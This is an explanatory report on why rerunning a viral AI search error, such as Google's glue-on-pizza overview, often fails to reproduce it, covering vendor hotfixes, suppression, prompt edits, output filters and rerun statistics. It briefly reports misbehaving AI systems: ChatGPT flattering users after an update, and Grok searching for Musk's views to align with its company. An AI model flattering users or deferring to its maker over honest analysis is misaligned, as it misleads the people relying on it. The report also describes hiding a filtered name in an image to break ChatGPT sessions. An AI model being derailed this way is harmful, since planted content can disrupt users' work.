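# Vendor hotfixes and query-specific suppression when reproducing viral AI search errors

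## How AI search answers are produced and what it means to reproduce an error

An AI search product retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them. The one most people have seen is Google's AI Overview, a model-written summary that may appear above the ordinary search results. In late May 2024, about a week after Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, a screenshot spread on X in which the search "cheese not sticking to pizza" brought up advice to add glue to the sauce. Digital Trends (2024) gave the source as an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was plainly a joke. A Lifehacker reporter also got a glue recommendation, but by the time the reporter's article appeared, people who repeated such searches were likely to find only a notice that no AI Overview was available.

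If someone first hears of the glue answer at that point, types in the original query (the exact wording in the viral report) and sees nothing wrong, they have learned very little. The screenshot may have been fake, Google may have fixed whatever led its system to treat a joke as cooking advice, or it may only have blocked that one search. A failed reproduction, meaning an attempt to repeat a reported error in which the error does not appear, is consistent with all three explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing roughly how the answer is produced, because a vendor can intervene at several points and the answer can also change without any intervention.

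### From query to answer

Google has described the process only in outline. The order below is simplified, and some steps probably overlap.

Google's software first interprets the user's query, and a model may turn it into several, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a person wants to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Errors can start at this stage. In 2026 users noticed that typing the word "ignore" disrupted AI Overviews. According to PPC Land (2026), Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in June that the system had taken the word for a command when it should have offered a definition.

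The system must also decide whether to show an AI answer at all. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions: the overview must add something to the ordinary results, and Google's systems must have high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to keep overviews away from dangerous topics and from "data voids", searches for which the web holds little good information. It does not publish the thresholds. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) calls this logic entirely opaque to outsiders, though its crawl of trending searches found that queries phrased as questions produce an overview far more often than other queries do. The confidence condition suggests that at least part of the decision happens after the system has found some pages or drafted some text, since before then it has little to assess.

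Next, the system fetches pages from Google's search index, with help from the ranking systems that order ordinary results, and the model draws on those pages as well as its training. This design is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear anywhere on the first page of results for the same query. Another famous error of May 2024, the advice to eat rocks, arose during retrieval. Google explained in a blog post that month that hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks a person should eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the overview linked to it.

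Then a model, a customised version of Google's Gemini, writes the answer. Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each candidate token *i* the model computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and, in the usual set-up, draws one token at random according to them:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

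The temperature, *T*, controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the model has two candidates, a sensible one with a probability of 90% and one that leads to glue with a probability of 10%. At *T* = 0.5 the second probability falls to about 1.2%, and it approaches zero as *T* does. Researchers who want repeatable output therefore lower the temperature. Xu and colleagues, for example, set it to 0 in the model they used to check the claims in AI Overviews. Google doesn't give a temperature in its public descriptions of its products.

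Filters check the result. Google lists SafeSearch, which screens out explicit material, along with anti-spam systems and content policies, and says that AI Overviews should only contain information that web results support. The glue advice could have passed a crude version of that last test, since a web page did support it.

Finally, the results page displays the text with its links. It shows only the start of a long overview until the user clicks "Show more", so a screenshot taken before then may leave out a qualification or another error further down.

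Randomness in the strict sense enters wherever a model generates text, including both the fan-out queries and the final answer. If the model generates different fan-out queries, the system may retrieve different pages, so the final text can differ even if the writing model runs at a temperature of zero. If the decision to show an answer depends on confidence in that answer, the overview could appear on one run and not on the next.

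Other variation looks random to the person searching but has specific causes. Web pages come and go, and Google keeps revising its systems. Google also tested AI Overviews on a portion of its search traffic before launch, according to its 2024 post. If it tests revisions the same way, two people can run the same search in the same minute on different versions of the product.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

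A report of a mistake by "Google's AI" may refer to either AI Overviews or AI Mode. AI Overviews appear without the user asking for them. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn the feature off, but they can apply a "Web" filter to show only links. AI Mode has its own tab, gives longer answers and accepts follow-up questions. Google's *A closer look inside AI Mode* traces the idea to user research, which found that some people were deliberately trying to trigger more AI Overviews.

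AI Overviews and AI Mode also differ in how they produce answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* summarises a talk in which a Google speaker described an AI Overview as a normal search with a few fan-out queries and an AI layer on top, whereas AI Mode runs on newer and larger infrastructure. Google's developer documentation says that the two may use different models and techniques and that their answers and links will vary. Within AI Mode, according to Google's help page, users can choose a "Pro" or "Fast" model, and a personalisation feature draws on their earlier searches and Maps activity, as well as Gmail and Google Photos if they connect them.

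A person who reads about a bad AI Overview and tries the query in AI Mode has tested a different product. The mistake is easy to make, and the products are becoming harder to tell apart. On phones, a user can already continue from an AI Overview into AI Mode with the context of the first search preserved. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that Google is merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience.

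Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly active users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. At that scale, even a very rare error will reach someone who takes a screenshot.

### What a viral report leaves out

The typical report consists of a screenshot and a query. The query may be visible in the screenshot, or the person posting it may supply it from memory. The report usually lacks the exact time, the place, the account, the device, the pages the system had retrieved and the model version.

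Ordinary search results vary with location. Xu and colleagues thought AI Overviews may well vary too, so they limited their findings to what a user in the United States would see. They also started every search in a fresh browser profile with no cookies or history, and they say their study cannot show how a user's profile affects AI Overviews. For each overview, they saved the text, the cited links and the addresses of the first-page results. Screenshots shared on social media rarely preserve even the links, and without them it is hard to work out what went wrong. Lifehacker remarked that finding the origin of the glue answer took some digging.

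The glue case shows that such reports can be imprecise about exact wording. Digital Trends quotes an overview that proposes "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to make the sauce tackier. The Fortune article *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes the same quantity in a differently worded sentence, and Lifehacker's reporter got a recommendation for Elmer's glue. The published accounts don't show whether these were three runs of one query, answers to different queries, or misquotations.

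A screenshot does not prove that the answer ever appeared. In May 2024, Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots", including some about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. That is reasonable advice as long as the product has not changed. Once the vendor has withheld the AI answer for a query, anyone who runs the search will see no answer above the results, whether the screenshot was real or fake.

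### Three questions inside "does it reproduce?"

People who ask whether an error reproduces may want to know any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

People who try to reproduce an error may want to know whether it occurred. A search run a week later is only weak evidence either way. Better evidence would be a second person who got the same answer at the time, a saved copy of the results page, or an admission by the vendor. The glue advice did appear. Lifehacker's reporter saw a version of it, and Google named glue on pizza as an example of the unhelpful advice that forums can supply to AI Overviews.

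They may want to know whether the original query still produces the error. Repeating the search in the same words is the right test for this, subject to the chance variation described above. Roytburg writes that in June 2024 Fortune's reporters tried various searches for pizza, cheese and glue, and no AI Overview came up.

Or they may want to know whether the underlying fault remains and the system would still make the same kind of mistake when asked about something else. The original query is a poor test of this, because it is the one query the vendor is sure to have looked at. Roytburg's article also cites a report by The Verge that anyone who asked Google how much glue to add to pizza still got the recommendation.

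Within a few weeks, a reader who asked only whether the glue error was reproducible could have found three different answers: yes, apparently no, and probably yes.

### Working vocabulary

A *confound* is a difference between two tests, other than the one being studied, that could explain the result by itself. Suppose a screenshot shows an error on a laptop in Ohio on Wednesday, and the error is gone when someone repeats the search on a phone in Leeds on Saturday. Place, device and day are all confounds, so the repeat alone can't show that the vendor changed something. It also can't show that the screenshot was false, because a change by the vendor is another confound.

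A *hotfix* is a quick change that a vendor makes after someone reports an error, targeting the reported query or a narrow group of queries. For example, an engineer might stop the system from using a particular Reddit comment when someone asks about pizza. *Suppression* is a hotfix that withholds the AI answer instead of correcting it, such as a rule that blocks the overview for any search containing both "cheese" and "pizza". The notice shown to people who repeated the glue searches looks like suppression, but a wider restriction on when overviews appear could also have produced it.

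A *general repair* removes the underlying fault for every query that would trigger it. For the "ignore" bug, a special rule for that word would be a hotfix, while a general repair would stop the system from treating any word as a command when the user wants a definition. Reid said that Google had found and fixed the bug, but PPC Land's account of the interview does not make clear which kind of fix it was, and someone outside Google who searched only for "ignore" could not tell either.

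Testers therefore move away from the original wording. A *paraphrase* is a request for the same information in other words, such as "why does the cheese slide off my pizza" instead of "cheese not sticking to pizza". A *neighbouring prompt* is a request for different information that should trigger the same fault, such as the question about how much glue to add, which is about a quantity rather than a remedy.

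Choosing a neighbouring prompt requires first defining the fault, which can be difficult. When the glue advice resurfaced in June 2024, the overview cited a Business Insider article about the original blunder instead of relying on Reddit. 9to5Google also described AI Overviews using coverage of the episode to keep recommending glue. If the original fault was treating a forum joke as advice, this was a new fault with the same result, but if it was failing to distinguish a page that mentions a bad idea from one that recommends it, the original fault was still present.

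## What vendors change after an AI search error goes viral

By the time the glue advice resurfaced in June 2024, Google had withheld some AI Overviews and limited which pages other Overviews could draw on. Other vendors have added instructions to their models' prompts, blocked certain words from appearing in answers, or replaced a model. Some of these changes affect far more queries than others, and outsiders often can't tell which one a vendor has made.

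### Google's response in May 2024

The Verge reported in late May 2024 that Google was manually disabling AI Overviews for specific searches as screenshots of bad answers spread. Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth told The Verge in an email that the company was "taking swift action", which Lifehacker took to mean removing certain offending answers. In its full statement, which appears in Android Authority's *Google is playing whack-a-mole with disastrous AI Overviews gone viral* (2024), Google said that the vast majority of overviews were high quality, that many of the viral examples came from uncommon queries, and that it had been unable to reproduce some of them. It said it was acting quickly "where appropriate under our content policies" and using the examples to develop broader improvements, some of which it had begun to release.

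Google confirmed that it was acting quickly but did not say how. The claim that its staff manually disabled AI Overviews for individual searches comes from The Verge's reporting.

A few days later, Liz Reid gave a longer account on Google's blog. She wrote that Google doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but works on updates that help with broad sets of queries, including ones it has not seen yet. She also mentioned "established processes" for removing responses that break its policies. The two statements are compatible if "simply" means "only", since Google would then be removing individual answers as well as making wider changes. Reid said Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements and described some of them. The table below sorts these by type, with some guesswork because she gave each only a line or two.

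| What Google reported | Type of change | Queries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Action on individual overviews that violate content policies | Withholding the answer for particular queries | The offending query, and perhaps close variants |
| Better detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't show an overview | Withholding the answer for a class of queries | Anything the detector classifies as nonsense |
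| "Triggering restrictions" where overviews were not proving helpful | Withholding the answer for a class of queries | Not specified |
| Further "triggering refinements" for health | Withholding the answer for a class of queries | Some health searches |
| Limits on satire and humour | Excluding or demoting sources | Any query that would have led to such pages |
| Limits on user-generated content where it could offer misleading advice | Excluding or demoting sources | Mainly requests for advice that lead to forums |

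Four of these six changes withhold the overview, and the other two restrict the material it draws on. None of them clearly makes the model better at telling a joke from a recommendation. Google may have made such improvements too, since the list was only a sample. Reid wrote that in a small number of cases where overviews had misread a web page, Google either improved its algorithms or removed the response, but she didn't say how often it did each.

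Reid also wrote that Google found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. This figure covers overviews that are potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise in breach of policy. It is not an error rate, because it may leave out answers that are merely wrong. It also counts each query once, however many people searched for it. If overviews had appeared on 700 million different queries, for example, the figure would imply fewer than 100 violations, even if one of those queries had gone viral and a million people had tried it. Staff could feasibly deal with so few violations individually.

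### Withholding the AI answer

The narrowest change is to list queries for which the product shows no AI answer, leaving the model, its sources and its instructions as they were. Adding a query to the list requires no training and little testing, so a vendor could probably do it within hours, though Google has not published any timings. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports that its writer confirmed AI Overviews was recommending eating one to three rocks a day, and that the advice had gone by the day of publication. This gives a sense of how quickly the advice disappeared, but doesn't show what Google had changed.

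How far a block of this kind reaches depends on how the software matches queries to the list. If it requires an exact match, "how many rocks should I eat" would bring up no overview, while "how many rocks should I eat each day" might still bring up the bad one. The software could also ignore small differences or look for a combination of keywords. A more flexible method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software would withhold the answer whenever the embedding of a new query, *q*, is close enough to the embedding of a blocked query, *b*:

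(*q* · *b*) / (|*q*| |*b*|) ≥ *τ*

The left side is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and *τ* is a threshold the vendor chooses. A lower threshold catches more rewordings but also blocks more harmless searches. Google hasn't disclosed which method it uses, so outsiders can only infer how far its blocks extend, including when it later removed overviews from some searches about liver tests.

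The user sees either ordinary results with no overview above them or a notice that no overview is available. Google also shows no overview for many queries it has never blocked, so a missing overview with no notice looks the same as normal operation.

Vendors can also withhold AI answers for a whole class of queries, which they can recognise with, for example, keywords or a classifier (a model that sorts queries into categories). A keyword rule could be ready as quickly as a list, but a classifier for nonsensical questions presumably takes longer, because engineers have to check that it doesn't catch sensible ones.

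After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta programmed its chatbot, Meta AI, to give a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information about the shooting. *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024), by the company's vice-president for global policy, explains that Meta did this because the event was too recent for the model's training data and early reports online were full of confusion and conspiracy theories. Some users complained that the chatbot was refusing to talk about the shooting. The block also had gaps, even though it covered a single news event and Meta had good reason to make it complete. According to Kaplan, Meta AI still gave wrong answers in a small number of cases, and sometimes denied that the shooting had happened.

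Google may have restricted AI Overviews for many more searches than the classes on its list cover. While writing about the glue episode, Lifehacker's reporter ran about two dozen ordinary searches, including "how to make banana pudding" and a request for the last three US presidents. AI Overviews had answered such questions correctly before, but this time none appeared. The reporter suspected a connection with the "swift action". This informal test is only weak evidence of a general cutback, because there was no measured trigger rate (the share of runs in which any AI answer appears) from the previous week to compare it with. A general cutback might also explain the missing glue overviews.

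### Excluding or demoting sources

When a vendor restricts sources, the AI answer can still appear, but the model uses different material. The restriction may cover one page, one website or a whole type of content. Blocking a single page is probably quick. Google's limits on satire presumably took longer to build because they need software that can recognise satire, which was the original problem.

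Blocking the original source of an error can miss other pages that repeat it. The AI Overview with the rock advice linked to a republished copy of an article from The Onion, the satirical newspaper where the advice began. A ban on The Onion's own site would have missed that copy, though Platformer's writer suggested that Google could make considerable progress just by removing The Onion from its news sources. By June, the glue advice was also reaching AI Overviews through news coverage of the original error.

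Restricting forum content also affects queries that nobody complained about. Reid noted that forums are often a good source of first-hand information, and a model with less access to them will probably give worse answers to some questions, such as how to fix a faulty dishwasher. An outsider would see an overview with different links and text. If the restriction removes most of the useful pages, the system may show no overview at all, which would look just like suppression.

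Google has documented making changes of this type. It has not published a list of excluded pages, so whether it ever blocked the Reddit comment itself is not publicly known.

### Adding an instruction to the system prompt

A system prompt is text that the vendor gives the model before the user's message. Because it is written in ordinary language, staff can edit it without changing the model, and they can do so very quickly. Users objected to an earlier change in the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Independent, xAI's head of engineering said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company "immediately reverted it" once people pointed it out.

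The clearest example of a prompt change after a search error also comes from xAI. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and referred to itself as "MechaHitler", and the episode became a meme. Five days later, users found that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, gave its surname as "Hitler". TechIssuesToday (2025) quoted one user who said people had replicated the result repeatedly. By 15 July xAI had published an explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025). xAI said that Grok has no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the internet and picked up the meme. xAI also said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic, to align itself with the company.

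xAI responded to both problems by changing its prompts, and it published the new wording on GitHub, a site for sharing code. On opinions, it instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, the new text warned that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching there. xAI later added the words "even when asked". That suggests that the first version failed when users explicitly requested a search, although xAI didn't give its reason.

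The identity instruction applies to any question about Grok, so it is broader than a block on "What is your surname?". But the underlying weakness was that the model found a joke online and repeated it as fact, and the new wording would not prevent this when a user asks about another person or company. The instruction is therefore a hotfix by the definitions used here.

Anthropic's published prompts for its chatbot, Claude, show that such instructions can be temporary. The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included an instruction to count letters or words by assigning a number to each before answering, apparently in response to language models' well-known failure to count the Rs in "strawberry". Breunig (2025) had guessed that lines of this kind were hotfixes. When he compared this prompt with Claude 4's, all of the lines he had identified were gone. The Claude 4 prompt also had a new instruction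 not to open replies by praising the user's question. Breunig linked it to an update that had made OpenAI's ChatGPT flatter its users about a month earlier, and reasoned that Anthropic had not had time to deal with the same tendency through training.

A similar removal followed in April 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev (2026), the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 no longer included a clarification about the Trump presidency, because the model's training data now covered it. Anthropic publishes the wording changes, but it did not label these lines as hotfixes. That interpretation comes from outside observers. Willison (2025) makes a similar inference in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, where he suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before its developers told it not to.

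An instruction can also suppress a behaviour without changing what the model has learned. In April 2026, Willison quoted a line from the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The next day, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit of mentioning them to the incentives that had shaped the models' behaviour, starting with GPT-5.1.

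Someone who sees only the answers will notice that the reply has changed, and may find that the tone or format of other conversations has changed too. Reading the prompt would show whether an edit to it was responsible, but published prompts are an incomplete guide. When xAI explained the posts of 8 July, it blamed several lines in the prompt, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that for current models the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used with web search turned on, which are the most relevant here. Google's public description of its May 2024 changes doesn't mention prompts, but Google may still have changed them.

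### Filtering the output

An output filter checks the model's output and blocks it if it contains a forbidden string. In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It began a reply, deleted the text and showed an error message. 404 Media found the same behaviour with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter and lists three more names that triggered them: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Hood's was probably the first. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI agreed in April 2023, within his 28-day deadline, to filter out the false statements, and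 Ars Technica's reporters noticed in mid-2023 that ChatGPT broke down at his name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, citing a Washington Post article that never existed.

The explanation fits these cases well but leaves others open. Ars Technica also tried the name of Mark Walters, who had filed a defamation suit against OpenAI, and ChatGPT handled it normally. OpenAI did not respond to Ars Technica's questions about the names. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the company first responded to questions about "David Mayer" by referring in general terms to protecting people's privacy, and later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. OpenAI then lifted that block, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* noted that other names still triggered the error. OpenAI has confirmed that a tool could stop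 a name from appearing, but the link between the other names and earlier complaints is an inference by reporters, and it is strong in Hood's case.

A string filter is simple to write and can take effect as soon as the vendor installs it. Because it matches words rather than the subject of the query, it can also block unrelated requests. ChatGPT would fail whenever a filtered name came up, so a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used it to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an attacker could end a ChatGPT session by hiding the name in faint type inside an image. Ars Technica noted that a website owner might similarly add a filtered name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. In an AI search product, a filter could therefore block an answer because a retrieved page contains a word the user never typed.

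This intervention can leave the most visible trace of all, because a reply that starts and then vanishes shows that the system had already produced some text. There is no such trace if the product checks the whole answer before displaying any of it. The name filter also did not affect OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers use its models in their own software, so a researcher who tested the names only there would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's system prompt updates don't apply to its API either, so tests run only through that API would miss them too.

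### Retraining

Retraining changes the numerical weights that determine a model's output. It can affect any query, including many unrelated to the complaint, and is usually much slower than the other changes. The flattery episode at OpenAI illustrates this difference in speed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the faulty update to 25 April 2025. Late the following Sunday, according to a passage that Willison quotes, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began returning users to the earlier model. It could do this within days only because the earlier model already existed, and training a replacement would have taken longer.

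Vendors may not tell users about such changes. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the faulty update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. To outsiders, retraining may therefore look like any other change, except that unrelated answers are likely to shift at the same time.

Retraining also may not fix the general problem. Breunig checked whether Claude 4 still needed the counting instruction by asking it how many Rs are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly dealt with the old problems through training. That is plausible, but "strawberry" is the best-known letter-counting question, and a developer trying to avoid further embarrassment would be sure to include it in training. A model could learn that answer without learning to count letters in general. Asking about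 an obscure word would have been a better test.

Google may have retrained its model after the errors of May 2024, but Reid's post doesn't mention it. Retraining may not have been the obvious remedy for an error that began with the choice of web pages.

### General repair and how Google looks for one

A general repair corrects the answers to every query that triggered the fault, and it can take almost any technical form. If the fault is a mistake in ordinary code, correcting one line may be enough. If the model tends to treat jokes as factual claims, a repair might require new training, better retrieval and a way to indicate what kind of page the model is processing. General repairs have no typical completion time. Outsiders would see correct answers to the original query and to any other affected queries they tried, but they can test only a sample.

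In a June 2026 podcast interview summarised by PPC Land, Reid said that when an error attracts attention, Google assembles a team, which works out whether the error is a bug or a systemic quality issue and then starts on a fix. The "ignore" error was a bug, caused by a conflict that arose when Google expanded its dictionary-style explanations to many more words and languages.

Once engineers find a conflict like this one, they can remove it, and the error should stop. A systemic quality issue, such as a tendency to treat satire as fact, may have no single cause, and work on it is more likely to lower the error rate (the share of runs in which the error appears) than to bring it to zero. PPC Land's summary doesn't indicate whether Google withholds AI answers while the team is working, but the events of May 2024 suggest it sometimes does.

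### The case for and against narrow fixes

Vendors have good reason to start with a fast, narrow fix. If an AI search product is telling people to drink urine to pass a kidney stone, one of the viral answers Android Authority listed, each hour of delay exposes more people to the advice, and a viral post sends more of them to look. Finding the cause takes time. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI had to run a series of experiments to identify the lines responsible, according to its account in Willison. These included ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. A broad change made before that work is complete could easily cause new errors. Blocking a few queries is less risky and easy to undo. OpenAI justified its Sunday-night prompt edit similarly, as a way to limit the damage while it restored the older model, and Kaplan defended Meta's block by arguing that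 no answer was better than a false one.

The argument is strongest when a wrong answer could injure someone and weaker when it would only embarrass the company. Reid made a similar distinction when she said that medical and financial queries get additional scrutiny before launch. The argument also assumes that the vendor is working on a repair. Critics worry that a hotfix can replace the repair, because most of the public pressure ends once the embarrassing answer is gone.

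Some evidence supports this worry. ChatGPT was still failing on Brian Hood's name in December 2024, about a year and a half after reporters first noticed the problem. Meta was slow to lift its block on questions about the Trump shooting, and Kaplan conceded that the company should have updated the responses sooner. Meta made a more direct admission in a dispute with the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Parvini (2025), in *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*, reports that Starbuck discovered in August 2024 that Meta AI was falsely linking him to the riot at the US Capitol. He alleges in his lawsuit that Meta let the false claims continue for months after he complained and then "fixed" the problem by wiping his name from the chatbot's written responses. Starbuck said this failed too, because his name still came up in news stories and users could then ask the chatbot about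 him. These are one side's claims, but Kaplan replied publicly that he was sorry "that the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem."

These cases don't show that narrow fixes usually replace repairs, because journalists are more likely to write about a block that lingers than one that a vendor removes after solving the problem. OpenAI's prompt edit and Anthropic's deleted instructions seem to have been temporary. The more practical objection to hotfixes is that vendors rarely announce when they begin or end. If Google said it had lifted a block on a particular search, anyone could run that search and check whether the overview had returned without the error.

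## Why failing to reproduce a viral error proves little

Because vendors seldom announce a hotfix, someone who reruns the original query and gets a clean result has at least six explanations to consider.

| Explanation of the clean rerun | Was the report genuine? | Could the same fault still affect other queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fabricated the screenshot | No | There may never have been a fault |
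| The error is rare and the tester missed it by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Web pages or their rankings changed | Yes | Yes, wherever similar pages turn up |
| The tester had another version of the product, another device or another account | Yes | Yes |
| The vendor applied a hotfix, or cut back AI answers more widely | Usually | Yes |
| The vendor made a general repair | Yes | No |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, an error may be rare, and the vendor may also have blocked the query. A clean rerun fits all six explanations equally well, so it gives no reason to favor the first or the last, even though those are the reassuring ones.

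### Fabricated screenshots

Anyone can fake a screenshot of an AI Overview in a minute or two by using a desktop browser's developer tools to retype the page's text before capturing it. As the first examples spread in May 2024, Google's spokesperson told The Verge that the company had seen examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", in an email quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Scrambles to Fix AI After ‘Glue on Pizza’ Glitch*.

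Google's claim that an image was doctored is different from its claim that it couldn't reproduce an answer. If Google knew that an image was doctored, the report was false. But staff who merely failed to reproduce an answer were in much the same position as anyone else who had tried. An employee who ran a query three times would have an 86% chance of missing an error that appears in one run out of 20.

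In a Google blog post a few days later, Liz Reid was firmer about the screenshots on dogs in cars, smoking in pregnancy and depression, writing that those overviews "never appeared". Google presumably has records of what it displayed, so this denial deserves more weight than an outsider's failed rerun. But the company had an interest in the answer, and it published no records that others could check.

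Journalists had trouble telling the real examples from the fakes. PYMNTS listed the smoking advice among results that had apparently come from Google. Quartz described another viral case, in which an overview suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The same article quoted Reid's statement that the depression results were fake.

Google's advice that people run the search themselves was already unreliable for some of these topics when the company gave it, because the same post announced the new restrictions on health queries. A reader who searched for smoking in pregnancy might have found no overview, whether the screenshot was real or fake.

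If repeating the search does reproduce the error, the report was probably genuine, at least when the search takes place before news coverage of the error could influence the answer.

### How easily chance hides a real error

Suppose that the report is genuine and nothing has changed. Let *p* be the error rate. A single run is clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that all of *n* runs are clean is

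(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an error appears in 5% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in 20 runs is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> must be at most 0.05, where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of runs. So *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which rounds up to 59 runs for an error rate of 5%.

| Error rate | Chance that 20 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the error |
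|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, twenty runs without an error rule out only error rates above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An error rate of 1% could easily go undetected in twenty runs, yet it would produce about 10,000 wrong answers if a million people ran the query.

Viral errors are also quite likely to be rare ones. With billions of searches a day, some users will see errors that the system hardly ever makes, and people share those rather than sensible answers. A second, independent sighting suggests that an error is more common. Before Google intervened, a Lifehacker reporter got a glue recommendation and Platformer's writer got the advice about rocks, which would have been unlikely if those errors had appeared once in a thousand runs.

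The formula holds only if the runs are independent, and they may not be. Xu and colleagues point out that some responses to trending queries may be cached (stored and served again). Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, however, describes AI Overviews as generating a fresh response to each search. If Google did cache an answer for a day, 20 runs spread over four days would count as only four independent runs, and the chance of missing a 5% error would rise from 36% to 81%. Caching across days seems rare, if it happens at all. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text.

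### How much identical runs differ

The error rate of a particular viral answer is almost never known, but several studies have measured the rerun baseline, which is how much answers differ when someone repeats a query and changes nothing else. The most detailed is an audit of Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit's discussions and summarizes them with a language model. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, drew 10,000 queries from posts in 20 advice and support communities and submitted the whole set three times, about five hours apart. They kept the gaps short to limit the effect of new posts and votes.

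The overlap between two lists of sources is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Among queries from large communities, 41.8% of the pairs of runs had exactly the same sources, and the other pairs had a median overlap of 0.26. For queries from small communities, the share of identical pairs was 24.6%.

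Nearly all of this variation came from retrieval. In the large communities, answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of pairs of runs that found the same sources, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs that found different sources. So if an error comes from a single bad page, it should appear about as often as the system retrieves that page. Someone who reruns the query and gets other sources hasn't tested what the model does with the bad page.

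The audit also suggests that reruns are more informative for some queries than for others. In the large communities, 27.2% of queries returned identical sources in all three runs. An error in the answer to such a query would probably appear nearly every time until something changed, so a few clean runs would be much more informative. Refusals were even more consistent. Reddit Answers declined to answer about 1% of queries, and for 99.5% of all queries it either refused in all three runs or answered in all three.

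Reddit Answers searches one website, so its figures may not carry over to Google. For AI Overviews, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location. They found an average overlap of 0.66, about the score for two lists of ten sources with eight in common. Ordinary Google results were more stable, at 0.78. Other AI search products vary more. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports an overlap in cited web domains of about 0.30 for Google's Gemini chatbot, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

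Recommendations also change between runs. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) repeated prompts about products up to ten times on four AI search tools, including Google's AI Mode, and compared only runs within 24 hours of each other. The overlap between the brands named in the answers was 0.46 to 0.48 for consumer electronics and telecommunications.

None of these figures is an error rate. An answer's wording and links can change while the mistake remains. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes how fact-checkers searched Google Lens with several frames of a video that was almost certainly AI-generated. They got several different overviews, none of which mentioned that the footage was not real.

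Whether an overview appears at all seems to be less random than what it contains. In Xu and colleagues' data, two searches for the same query on different days matched on whether an overview appeared 95.92% of the time. Some of that agreement is automatic because most of their searches produced no overview, but if overviews had appeared at random at the overall rate of 13.7%, agreement would have been only about 76%. A tester who finds no overview where several people recently saw one therefore has less reason to blame chance than a tester who finds an overview with different text.

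### Devices, accounts and product versions

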